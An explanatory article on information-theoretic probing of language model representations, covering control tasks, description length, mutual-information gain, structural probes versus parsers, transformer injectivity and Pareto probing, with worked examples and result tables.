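# Adina Williams and information-theoretic probing of language model representations

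## Probes and the dispute over their accuracy, up to spring 2020

A language model turns each word it reads into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Nobody can tell by looking at the list whether it encodes grammar, so researchers train probes, small classifiers that predict a chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, from the vectors alone. Probes usually do well, but there are two possible explanations for this, and accuracy alone can't distinguish them. If a probe correctly predicts parts of speech from the vectors of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, BERT may encode parts of speech, or the probe may have learned to tag words by itself from the hundreds of thousands of labelled words it has seen.

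Adina Williams, a linguist at Facebook AI Research (now part of Meta), co-wrote a group of papers on this problem in 2020 with Tiago Pimentel, Ryan Cotterell and others. She had joined the company in October 2018 with a doctorate from New York University on how the brain processes syntax and meaning, and Meta AI's profile page, *Adina Williams*, lists her as a research scientist in New York. She is not the first author of any of the probing papers, so their arguments should be credited to the groups that wrote them. She gave her own view of what a test can show in an interview, Stanford's *Podcast episode* (2022). She said that brain imaging and model evaluation pose roughly the same problem, because in both the experimenter has to infer from the responses how a poorly understood system turns inputs into outputs. She also remarked that models had passed many synthetic language tests without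 it being clear why. Neuroscience had taught her to look for confounders and to ask "how do you actually create a good comparison, like a strong baseline", and much of the dispute over probes is about the lack of such a baseline.

### What a probe reads

A model's representation of a word is the vector it computes for that word. Older systems such as fastText give a word the same vector wherever it occurs, which is called a type-level embedding. BERT and the slightly older ELMo compute a contextual representation, which changes with the rest of the sentence.

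To train a probe, a researcher takes a corpus that linguists have labelled, runs the model over it and stores the vector for each word. The probe then learns to assign a high probability to the correct label given the vector, while the model stays frozen. The researcher scores the probe on sentences left out of its training. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the vector's numbers, while a multilayer probe adds one or more hidden layers and can learn more complicated rules.

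Two labelling tasks recur in this literature, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both with "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". Part-of-speech labelling identifies a word's class. "Love" is a noun in both sentences, but "blind" is an adjective in the first and a verb in the second. A type-level embedding of "blind" is the same in both, so any probe that uses it must predict the same label twice and get one wrong. Dependency labelling identifies the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on. The probe needs context here too, because "love" is the subject of the first sentence and the direct object in the second.

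### Measuring information in bits

Information theory offers a way to say how much a vector reveals about a label. The entropy of the label $T$ is the average uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the vector $R$:

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

Conditional entropy, $H(T \mid R)$, is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Mutual information is the difference:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

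In a toy corpus of eight words, "love" occurs four times, twice as a noun and twice as a verb. "Greed" occurs twice, always as a noun, and "forgive" occurs twice, always as a verb. Half the words are nouns and half are verbs, so the entropy of part of speech is 1 bit. The word alone determines the part of speech for "greed" and "forgive" but leaves 1 bit of uncertainty for "love", which makes up half the corpus. The conditional entropy is therefore 0.5 bits, and word identity carries 0.5 bits of information about part of speech. A contextual representation that always determines the part of speech carries the whole bit.

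The data-processing inequality adds that no function $c$ can create information about the label by transforming the vector:

$$I(T;R) \geq I(T;c(R))$$

Removing the context from the contextual representation, leaving only the word's identity, reduces the information from 1 bit to 0.5 bits. No probe of any size can recover the lost half bit from the reduced vector.

### The case for simple probes

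This inequality puzzled early users of probes. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, studied image classifiers, where each layer computes its output from the layer before, so a deeper layer can't hold more information about what is in the picture. Yet their linear probes became more accurate with depth. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probe's error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last.

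Alain and Bengio answered that a network rearranges information into a form that is easy to use. A file of raw hexadecimal code may contain everything in a photograph of a lion, and more, but a person in the savannah needs the photograph. A linear probe measures how easily information can be extracted. Linear probes also suit the task because their training cannot get stuck in a false optimum and because the network's own last layer is a linear classifier. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. They worried that probes with too many inputs might fit even random labels, which would make the readings meaningless.

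Other researchers objected that the vectors might encode useful properties non-linearly, and by 2019 multilayer probes were at least as popular as linear ones. Researchers had no agreed way to choose between the two.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed to measure how well a probe can perform without help from linguistic structure. For each word type, they drew a tag at random from the 45 tags used in the real data, in roughly the same proportions. Every occurrence of the word then got that tag, so if "love" drew "preposition", it was tagged as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

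They also built a control for syntax. Their dependency task was to find the word that a given word depends on (its head), without naming the relation between them. The control assigned each word type one of three arbitrary rules, which attached the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

The tests used ELMo's first contextual layer and almost 40,000 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of English text. Hidden layers had 1,000 units unless the table gives another size. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and discrepancies of 0.1 are due to rounding.

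| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Finding the head | Bilinear (linear in each word) | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Finding the head | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
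| Finding the head | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On parts of speech, the hidden layer raised the probe's accuracy by a tenth of a point and its ability to memorise arbitrary labels by more than twenty points. Cutting the layer to 10 units barely reduced part-of-speech accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not help, and the two-layer probe's selectivity fell from 4.2 to 3.4 with it. The case for linear probes is weaker on syntax, where multilayer probes correctly identified more syntactic heads even after tuning for selectivity. A bilinear probe may be unable to extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

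Multilayer probes often labelled singular names that end in -s, like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns. Linear probes did this much less. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the multilayer probes had detected signs of plurality and signs of being a name separately, then combined them. They offered this only as a hypothesis, but it illustrates how a probe could construct a label itself instead of finding it in the representation.

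Measuring selectivity also cast doubt on a comparison that people had thought settled. A linear probe tags parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6), but it is more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and the probe relies on it. Hewitt and Liang left open which layer represents parts of speech better. They suggested thinking of probes as craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than as thermometers.

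Pimentel and colleagues soon called the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy, but researchers have continued to use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It assigns random labels to positions in a chain of reasoning, whereas Hewitt and Liang assigned them to word types.

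### Scoring a probe by description length

Researchers using selectivity still had to search for a good probe by hand. In March 2020, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a different score, based on the number of bits needed to send the labels. In this setup, Alice and Bob both have the vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$, but only Alice has the labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because a label to which it gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. With 45 tags and no probe, each label takes about 5.5 bits. If the probe gives the right tag a probability of one half, the label takes 1 bit, and at 99% it takes about 0.015.

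Bob doesn't have the trained probe, though, so the cost of the probe has to enter the bill. The online code handles this by making both of them train it as they go. Alice sends a first small block of labels with no probe. Both sides train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels, blocks that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $q_i(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the probe gives a label after training on the first $t_i$ examples, the total is

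$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K + \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2\frac{1}{q_i(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

In the experiments, the first block was 0.1% of the data, and each later training set was about twice the size of the previous one. A probe that learns the task early can encode all the later blocks in few bits, so it uses fewer bits in total than a probe that needs most of the corpus to reach the same final accuracy.

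The clearest example is ELMo's lowest layer, which doesn't use context. A standard probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on the control task, which would suggest that the vectors encode random tags better than grammar. The online code was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. On the next layer, the gap widened, with codes of 96 and 515 kilobits. Across ten probe configurations at the lowest layer, comparing accuracies gave the wrong result in eight, while comparing code lengths gave the wrong result in none. Changing only the random seed could also reverse the accuracy ranking of ELMo's two upper layers, but their code lengths stayed well apart.

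Voita and Titov tried a second method, the variational code, which explicitly includes the probe's weights in the code length and prunes unneeded units. The probe for the model's lowest layer started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and shrank to 33 and 49 units for real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for random ones. The two codes showed the same main trends, which is some evidence that the same regularity in the vectors lets a probe learn from little data and stay small.

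On average, the code can't be shorter than the labels' entropy by more than the mutual information between the vectors and the labels. But two sets of vectors with equal mutual information can have very different code lengths, because extracting the labels may take far more effort from one set than from the other. Description length combines accuracy and effort in one number, an approach that drew objections from October 2020 onwards.

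### A probe against a parser

Until May 2020, the dispute was about how powerful a probe should be. That month, in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, including Williams, held the probe's power fixed and still got contradictory answers.

Their case was the structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning had introduced in 2019 to recover whole syntax trees. It learns a single matrix $B$ and measures the distance between two words with vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$ as

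$$d_B(w_i,w_j) = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert$$

Training pushes these distances towards the number of steps between the words in the annotated tree. In "greed can blind love", both "greed" and "love" depend on "blind", so they should be two steps apart. To recover a tree, one links all the words so that the links have the smallest total distance.

The rival was an ordinary parser with the same matrix and the same distance function. Only the training objective differed. This one adds up the distances along the correct tree and subtracts the total for the shortest tree the current distances allow:

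$$\ell = \sum_{(i,j)\in t} d_B(w_i,w_j) - \min_{t'}\sum_{(i,j)\in t'} d_B(w_i,w_j)$$

The parser's loss is zero when the two trees match. The parser therefore only needs to mark each pair of words as near or far, whereas the structural probe has to get all the distances in the right order.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained the parser and the structural probe on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser did better in seven languages, by 11.1 points in English, on the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of the tree's links that a model recovers. The structural probe did better in all nine on distance correlation (DSpr), which compares the rank order of predicted and true distances over every pair of words, including pairs far apart in the tree.

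How much syntax BERT appears to encode thus depends on the pairing of objective and metric, even with the same vectors and the same number of parameters. Using a simpler probe does not solve this. The result is not very surprising, since each model did best on what its training rewarded. Most of the parser's deficit in correlation had come from the form of its raw output. When the group turned each model's distances into a tree and counted steps in that tree to get new distances, the average gap shrank to 0.0006, in the parser's favour.

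One reviewer objected that a parser trained to produce trees cannot show whether BERT already contained them. The group agreed but replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into tables of distances. I find that reply hard to counter.

The reply seems sound, since every supervised probe is trained on the correct answers. The group tentatively recommended undirected attachment, which parsing researchers already understand well, and asked anyone who proposes a new metric to first show why it is worth having. Researchers still use structural probes on larger models. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) applied them to five models, up to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, and scored undirected attachment separately for each grammatical relation.

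## April 2020: probing as an estimate of mutual information

Selectivity and description length both penalize a probe for its power or effort. In April 2020, Pimentel and colleagues, including Williams, argued instead that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however large. If the aim of probing is to measure how much information a representation holds about a property, a probe estimates the mutual information between the two, and a better probe gives a better estimate. But they also argued that this aim, taken literally, makes probing a poor way to learn about representations.

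### Why the best probe gives the best estimate

Of the two terms in mutual information, the label entropy $H(T)$ is easy to estimate by counting labels in a corpus. The conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$ depends on the true probability $p(t \mid r)$ of each label given each vector, which nobody knows. A probe offers its own probabilities, $q(t \mid r)$, and its cross-entropy is the average number of bits it needs per label. Pimentel and colleagues split this cost into two parts:

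$$H_q(T \mid R) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(t \mid r)\right] = H(T \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(t \mid r)}{q(t \mid r)}\right]$$

The last term is the expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode the labels with the probe's probabilities instead of the true ones. Suppose that words with a certain vector are nouns three quarters of the time and verbs one quarter. The true uncertainty is 0.81 bits. A probe that gives each label a probability of one half has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, so the KL divergence for that vector is 0.19 bits.

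KL divergence is never negative, so cross-entropy is never below the true conditional entropy. This gives a lower bound on mutual information:

$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

For a given representation, the cross-entropies of different probes differ only in the number of wasted bits, so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound, however many layers it has. The bound applies to the probe's expected performance on the whole distribution, so the score has to come from held-out data. A large probe that memorises its training sentences and fails on new ones scores badly on that data and gives a loose bound, so no separate penalty for size is needed.

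The paper calls the distinction between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that has learned it a "false dichotomy", because a probe can label new words well only if their vectors contain information about the labels. Even if the probe has memorised that "greed" is a noun, it still has to identify "greed" from the vector, and the word's identity is itself information about its part of speech.

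### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues agreed with Hewitt and Liang that a probe's score needs a baseline. Instead of changing the labels, they changed the representation. A control function $\mathbf{c}$ removes chosen information from the vector, and the gain is the information that disappears with it:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;\mathbf{c}(R))$$

Their control functions remove context. Each one maps a contextual representation to the word it stands for, then looks up a type-level embedding of that word. In the toy corpus of "love", "greed" and "forgive", removing context loses half a bit of information, and this loss is the gain. By the data-processing inequality, the gain can't be negative. It equals the conditional mutual information $I(T;R \mid \mathbf{c}(R))$, which is the information about $T$ that the representation adds to the control.

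The label entropy is the same in both terms and cancels, so in practice one trains two probes, one on the contextual vectors and one on the control, and subtracts the first cross-entropy from the second. Each probe wastes some bits, so the estimate $\mathcal{G}_q$ is off by the difference:

$$\mathcal{G} = \mathcal{G}_q + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{context}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}}$$

The estimate is too low if the contextual probe misses more information than the control probe, and too high if the control probe misses more. The bound for a single representation can err in only one direction.

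### Why BERT holds no more and no less than the sentence

The central theorem needs one assumption, that every contextual representation is unique. No two sentences, and no two positions in a sentence, may ever produce exactly the same vector. One can then in principle recover the sentence $S$ from its vectors, so BERT has an inverse, $\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}$. Applying the data-processing inequality once in each direction gives

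$$I(T;S) \geq I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \geq I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S)$$

The chain of inequalities starts and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal. BERT's vectors therefore hold exactly as much information about any labelling task as the sentence does.

The proof does not depend on what BERT has learned. If someone gave every sentence an arbitrary serial number, the numbers would also hold all the information about its grammar, although no one could use them without the list matching numbers to sentences. Measuring how many bits of syntactic information BERT's vectors contain is therefore the same as measuring how many the sentence contains, which does not require BERT.

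The same goes for the gain. Under the uniqueness assumption, even the vector of a single word identifies its whole sentence. With perfect probes, the gain over a control that keeps only the word $W$ becomes

$$I(T;S) - I(T;W) = I(T;S \mid W)$$

The representation $R$ no longer appears in the expression. The remaining quantity is how much context reveals about a word's label once the word is known, which is a property of a language such as English or Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues therefore conclude that a perfect probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations".

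Real probes are imperfect, and Williams and her coauthors acknowledged that earlier work could also be read as showing that BERT makes syntax easier to extract. They left it to others to measure ease of extraction, but warned that counting a probe's layers would not be an adequate measure, since a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough.

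### The experiment in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain anyway, using multilingual BERT and the Universal Dependencies treebanks, collections of annotated sentences. For each estimate, they trained 50 multilayer probes with randomly chosen sizes and settings, kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and measured its cross-entropy on a test set. The main control was a fastText embedding for the language being tested. To predict dependency labels, the probe received the vectors of both the word and its head.

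In English, the entropy of the part-of-speech labels is 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the best probe on fastText left 0.39, so the estimated gain of BERT over fastText is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. The table shows the results for all eleven languages in bits, with gains also given as a percentage of label entropy. Some differences are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

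| Language | Training words (parts of speech) | Left given BERT | Left given fastText | Gain, parts of speech | Gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.30 (8.0%) |
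| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.36 (8.6%) |
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |

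BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a word's part of speech is mostly unambiguous, and that the task is therefore a poor test of what a contextual representation adds. BERT did better on dependency labels in every language, but by at most 12% (in English).

That 12% understates the gain because it is a share of the total entropy, most of which any decent word embedding removes. In English, fastText left 1.00 bits of entropy. BERT removed more than half of that, and accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

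The negative gains come from the error terms. In Turkish, the estimated gain was −0.13 bits. Since the true gain is at least zero, the error term for the BERT probe must be at least 0.13 bits larger than the one for the fastText probe, leaving aside sampling noise in the test set. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the negative gains to the difficulty of learning the right function from a finite training set. The size of the training set can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gain was positive in Marathi with 3,000 training words and negative in Finnish with more than 160,000.

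The same problem appears with a second control, one-hot embeddings, which give each word its own arbitrary vector that the probe learns to interpret. As long as no two words share a fastText vector, both controls hold the same information, namely the word's identity. Yet the best English probe left 0.64 bits of uncertainty with one-hot embeddings and 0.39 with fastText. With one-hot embeddings, a probe can only guess the label of a word that never occurred in training, whereas fastText places similar words near each other, which helps the probe label unseen words. The quarter-bit difference comes entirely from how easily a probe can learn from the two kinds of vector, and it is larger than BERT's whole estimated gain over fastText.

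### Objections to control tasks, and a reply

Pimentel and colleagues also criticised Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which remove ambiguity by giving each word a single random tag. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task, so the control doesn't resemble the task it is meant to be compared with. The ideal solution to the control task is a look-up table with no learned parameters, which returns the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since people also learn words by memorising them.

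Williams and her coauthors also rejected Hewitt and Liang's two examples. They argued that if a multilayer probe mistakes singular names ending in -s for plurals, the remedy is a more accurate probe, and that more complex probes are more accurate overall. This reply is weak for parts of speech, where the hidden layer had improved accuracy by only a tenth of a point. On the second example, which concerned ELMo's layers, they answered that an advantage that appears only with a linear probe shows that the information is more accessible in one layer, not that the other lacks it. That is right, but Hewitt and Liang may have been interested in accessibility.

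In September 2020, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the dichotomy. They rearranged the same equation:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}$$

Zhu and Rudzicz argued that a low cross-entropy can come from high mutual information, meaning the representation is rich, or from a low KL divergence, meaning the probe has learned the task. Part of the disagreement is about whether the "or" is exclusive. Pimentel and colleagues had taken Hewitt and Liang to mean that only one explanation could be true, whereas Zhu and Rudzicz allowed both at once.

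Zhu and Rudzicz concluded from the equation that a probe could succeed on vectors that lack the information, but a low KL divergence can't make up for missing information, because it can't fall below zero. The English score of 0.23 bits therefore means that BERT's vectors carry at least about 3.38 bits of information about part of speech, however the probe arrived at its answers. Only a bad score is ambiguous, since it could be due to either the vectors or the probe. Zhu and Rudzicz are right that cross-entropy mixes two quantities, and this matters for comparing representations, as the Turkish result shows.

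Their second claim was that control tasks and control functions are equivalent. If one measures both in cross-entropy, the error of each is the difference between a KL term for the real task and a KL term for the control, and the two errors are equal up to constants. The derivation assumes that the control task's labels are independent of the vectors and that the control function's vectors are independent of the labels. Neither of the original controls meets this condition. Hewitt and Liang's random tags depend on the word, which is why their probes could predict up to 93% of them. The fastText control keeps the word's identity, and with it most of the information about part of speech.

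The experiment is also weak evidence that selectivity and gain agree. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by each criterion. They reported that the two criteria "highly agree", but the rank correlations were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They considered this high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one type of control gave similar correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. Correlations this low suggest that all of these criteria would pick rather different probes.

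### Is every vector unique?

The equal-information theorem depends on BERT's vectors being unique, and Pimentel and colleagues argued for this only informally. They reasoned that there are countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors, and that even vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution would never coincide. But BERT computes its vectors rather than drawing them at random, and some of its operations, such as normalisation, can map different inputs to the same output.

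In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (October 2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved a version of the assumption for decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right models that include GPT and Llama. With probability one over the random choice of initial weights, such a model gives any two different prompts different vectors at their last token.

The proof starts with two prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the weights $\theta$:

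$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The prompts collide when $h$ is zero. Every component of the model is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near any point, so $h$ is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts therefore rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, one can switch off all the layers and choose different embeddings for the two positions or tokens. If they differ only earlier, one can set an attention head, a component that moves information between positions, so that the last position draws almost entirely on the first mismatch. There are finitely many prompts up to a fixed length, so the weights that make any pair collide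 still form a set with no volume, and random initial weights avoid them with probability one.

The result still holds after any finite number of gradient descent steps, even though training could in principle push the weights into a collision. Each step is also an analytic map that is locally invertible almost everywhere, so it can stretch or bend a region of weights but can't flatten it into a set of zero volume.

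The theorem requires a finite vocabulary and context length, smooth activation functions and step sizes between 0 and 1. It also assumes that weights and vectors are exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. Pimentel and colleagues had also set rounding aside. One can create collisions deliberately, for example by giving two words the same embedding.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. The smallest distance in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.62, far above the collision threshold of 0.000001. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest vectors. By their count, this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. Rounding the weights to 4 bits produced none either. Von Strauss (2025),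 in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found a few collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models after rounding the activations, the vectors themselves, to 4 bits, but none at 8 bits, so ordinary rounding doesn't seem to threaten the assumption.

Unique vectors can still be hard to decode. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried to reconstruct ten-token prompts from GPT-2's last layer. They recovered 66.9% exactly. With the same information in the vectors, they recovered 97.5% by doubling the number of search steps and considering 10,000 candidate tokens at each position instead of 2,000.

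The proof also covers untrained models, so random weights preserve the prompt as well as trained ones do. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, which Pimentel co-wrote, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models implement a simple algorithm for completing sentences such as "Kristi gave it to". They swapped parts of the models' internal states and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. With a sufficiently flexible non-linear map between states and algorithm, they got a perfect match even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. An unrestricted probe has the same problem, since it can in principle find any property of the sentence in an untrained network.

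None of this strictly proves that BERT's vectors are unique, though that remains a plausible assumption. BERT isn't decoder-only, and each of its vectors draws on words to both the left and the right. Much of the proof still applies, since unrestricted attention is also real-analytic and the construction that separates two prompts works with it. But the theorem concerns the last token of a left-to-right model, whereas Pimentel and colleagues need a unique vector at every position.

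That stronger assumption is false for decoder-only models, where a token's vector depends only on the words up to and including it. "Love" therefore has the same vector in "love is blind", where it is a noun, as in "love your neighbour", where it is a verb. No probe can tell the two apart from that vector, because the words that distinguish them come later. In "greed can blind love", the word comes last, so its vector can reflect the whole sentence. The equal-information theorem still holds for the full sequence of vectors, but a perfect probe on a single word would measure how much that word and the ones before it reveal about its label.

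## October 2020 onwards: weighing accuracy against complexity

The April 2020 paper had ended in an impasse, since a perfect probe measures how much a sentence reveals about its labels, whichever model turned the sentence into vectors. In October, Pimentel, Williams and Cotterell returned to the problem in *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020), written with Naomi Saphra of the University of Edinburgh. They accepted that researchers learn nothing about a representation by choosing probes for accuracy alone, but added that choosing them for simplicity alone gives absurd results.

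The simplest probes do better with one-hot codes, the arbitrary word vectors from the April experiment, than with BERT's vectors, even though one-hot codes hold no information about context. A word's identity is the best single clue to its part of speech, and a very simple probe can't use much else. One-hot codes present that identity directly, whereas BERT's vectors mix it with other information. Judged by the simplest probes, one-hot codes therefore encode more grammar than BERT. Hewitt and Manning had compared BERT with ELMo at several levels of probe complexity in 2019, and BERT did better at every level, but they had not included one-hot codes.

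### The Pareto frontier

Pimentel and colleagues proposed reporting accuracy and complexity together. Suppose one probe reaches 90% accuracy at complexity 5, another 88% at complexity 8, and another 93% at complexity 10. The 88% probe is excluded because the 90% probe is both simpler and more accurate. The remaining two form the Pareto frontier, the set of probes that no other probe beats in both accuracy and simplicity.

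To compare whole frontiers, one can measure the area under them, the Pareto hypervolume. If $a(c)$ is the best accuracy of any probe with complexity up to $c$, the hypervolume up to a maximum complexity $C$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

$$\frac{1}{C}\int_0^C a(c)\,dc$$

The researcher has to choose $C$, and a different choice can change the ranking. Pimentel and colleagues advised against publishing the number without the curves.

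They measured complexity in several ways. A linear probe's weights form a matrix $W$. The rank of $W$ is the number of its singular values $\sigma_i$ that aren't zero, or roughly the number of independent directions in the vector that the probe uses. The nuclear norm adds the singular values up:

$$\lVert W\rVert_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(W)$$

The nuclear norm is easier to optimise than matrix rank, because one can add $\lambda\lVert W\rVert_*$ to the training loss and vary $\lambda$ to get simpler or more complex probes.

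Neither measure works for multilayer probes, so Pimentel and colleagues measured how well those probes memorise. They shuffled the labels of the training words, trained the probe on them, and used its accuracy on those same words as the measure of its complexity. Unlike in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, each occurrence of a word gets its own label, so the probe can't succeed by learning one label per word. A stricter version also shuffles the words of the text, which removes any sentence structure that might make memorising easier.

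### The objection to description length

Voita and Titov's description length also penalises a probe for its complexity, but it combines accuracy and complexity into one number. Pimentel and colleagues objected that this number depends on a prior, a probability distribution over probes that researchers must choose in advance. A probe takes few bits to describe if the prior gives it high probability, so researchers can always "hack" the prior to make a favoured probe look simple. This objection applies most clearly to the variational code, which sends the probe's weights. The online code needs no explicit prior over weights, and Pimentel and colleagues noted that it allows comparisons between probes of any kind.

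Their illustration of the point contains a mistake. To show that penalising the nuclear norm amounts to choosing a Gaussian prior, they equated $\lVert W\rVert_*^2$ with $\operatorname{tr}(W^\top W)$. But the trace is the sum of the squared singular values (the squared Frobenius norm), while the squared nuclear norm is the square of the sum of the singular values. For the 2×2 identity matrix, whose singular values are both 1, the squared nuclear norm is 4 and the trace is 2.

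The difference affects which matrices count as simple. A 2×2 matrix $A$ with $\sqrt{2}$ in one corner and zeros elsewhere has the same $\mathrm{tr}(A^\top A)$ as the identity matrix, 2, but its squared nuclear norm is 2 rather than 4. The Gaussian prior therefore treats the two matrices as equally simple, although $A$ has rank 1 and the identity has rank 2. This doesn't affect the experiments, which penalised the nuclear norm directly. The objection also still holds, and the two matrices illustrate it.

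### Results in five languages

Pimentel and colleagues tested multilingual BERT, fastText, one-hot codes and fixed random vectors in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. For English, they also tested RoBERTa and ALBERT, two variants of BERT. For each combination of language, representation and labelling task, they trained 100 linear probes and 50 probes with up to five hidden layers. Half of the linear probes had a nuclear norm penalty and the other half had a limit on rank.

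In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, at every level of complexity as measured by the nuclear norm, either fastText or one-hot codes gave a more accurate part-of-speech probe than BERT did. One-hot codes could not have beaten BERT at every level alone, since in Finnish, for instance, their hypervolume was 0.84, against 0.86 for BERT and 0.90 for fastText. In English, one-hot codes gave the most accurate simple probes and ALBERT the most accurate complex ones.

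I would not read too much into the nuclear norm here.

The penalty on the probe's matrix $W$ depends on the scale of the vectors, because multiplying every vector by ten lets a matrix a tenth of the size make the same predictions. One-hot codes benefit in particular, because Pimentel and colleagues trained their vectors along with the probe but penalized only $W$. Training could therefore lower the penalty by making the vectors larger and the matrix smaller. Rank doesn't change with scale. They reported a similar trend for rank, but in Finnish it reverses the order of the hypervolumes, with BERT at 0.80 and fastText at 0.78.

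The multilayer probes gave almost flat frontiers, meaning that probes with little capacity to memorise were about as accurate as those with a lot. The labelling tasks may be too easy. A lookup table of the most common tags in the training data labelled from 72% (Marathi) to 87% (Finnish) of words correctly, and a similar table for dependency labels got 58% to 68%.

### A call for harder tasks

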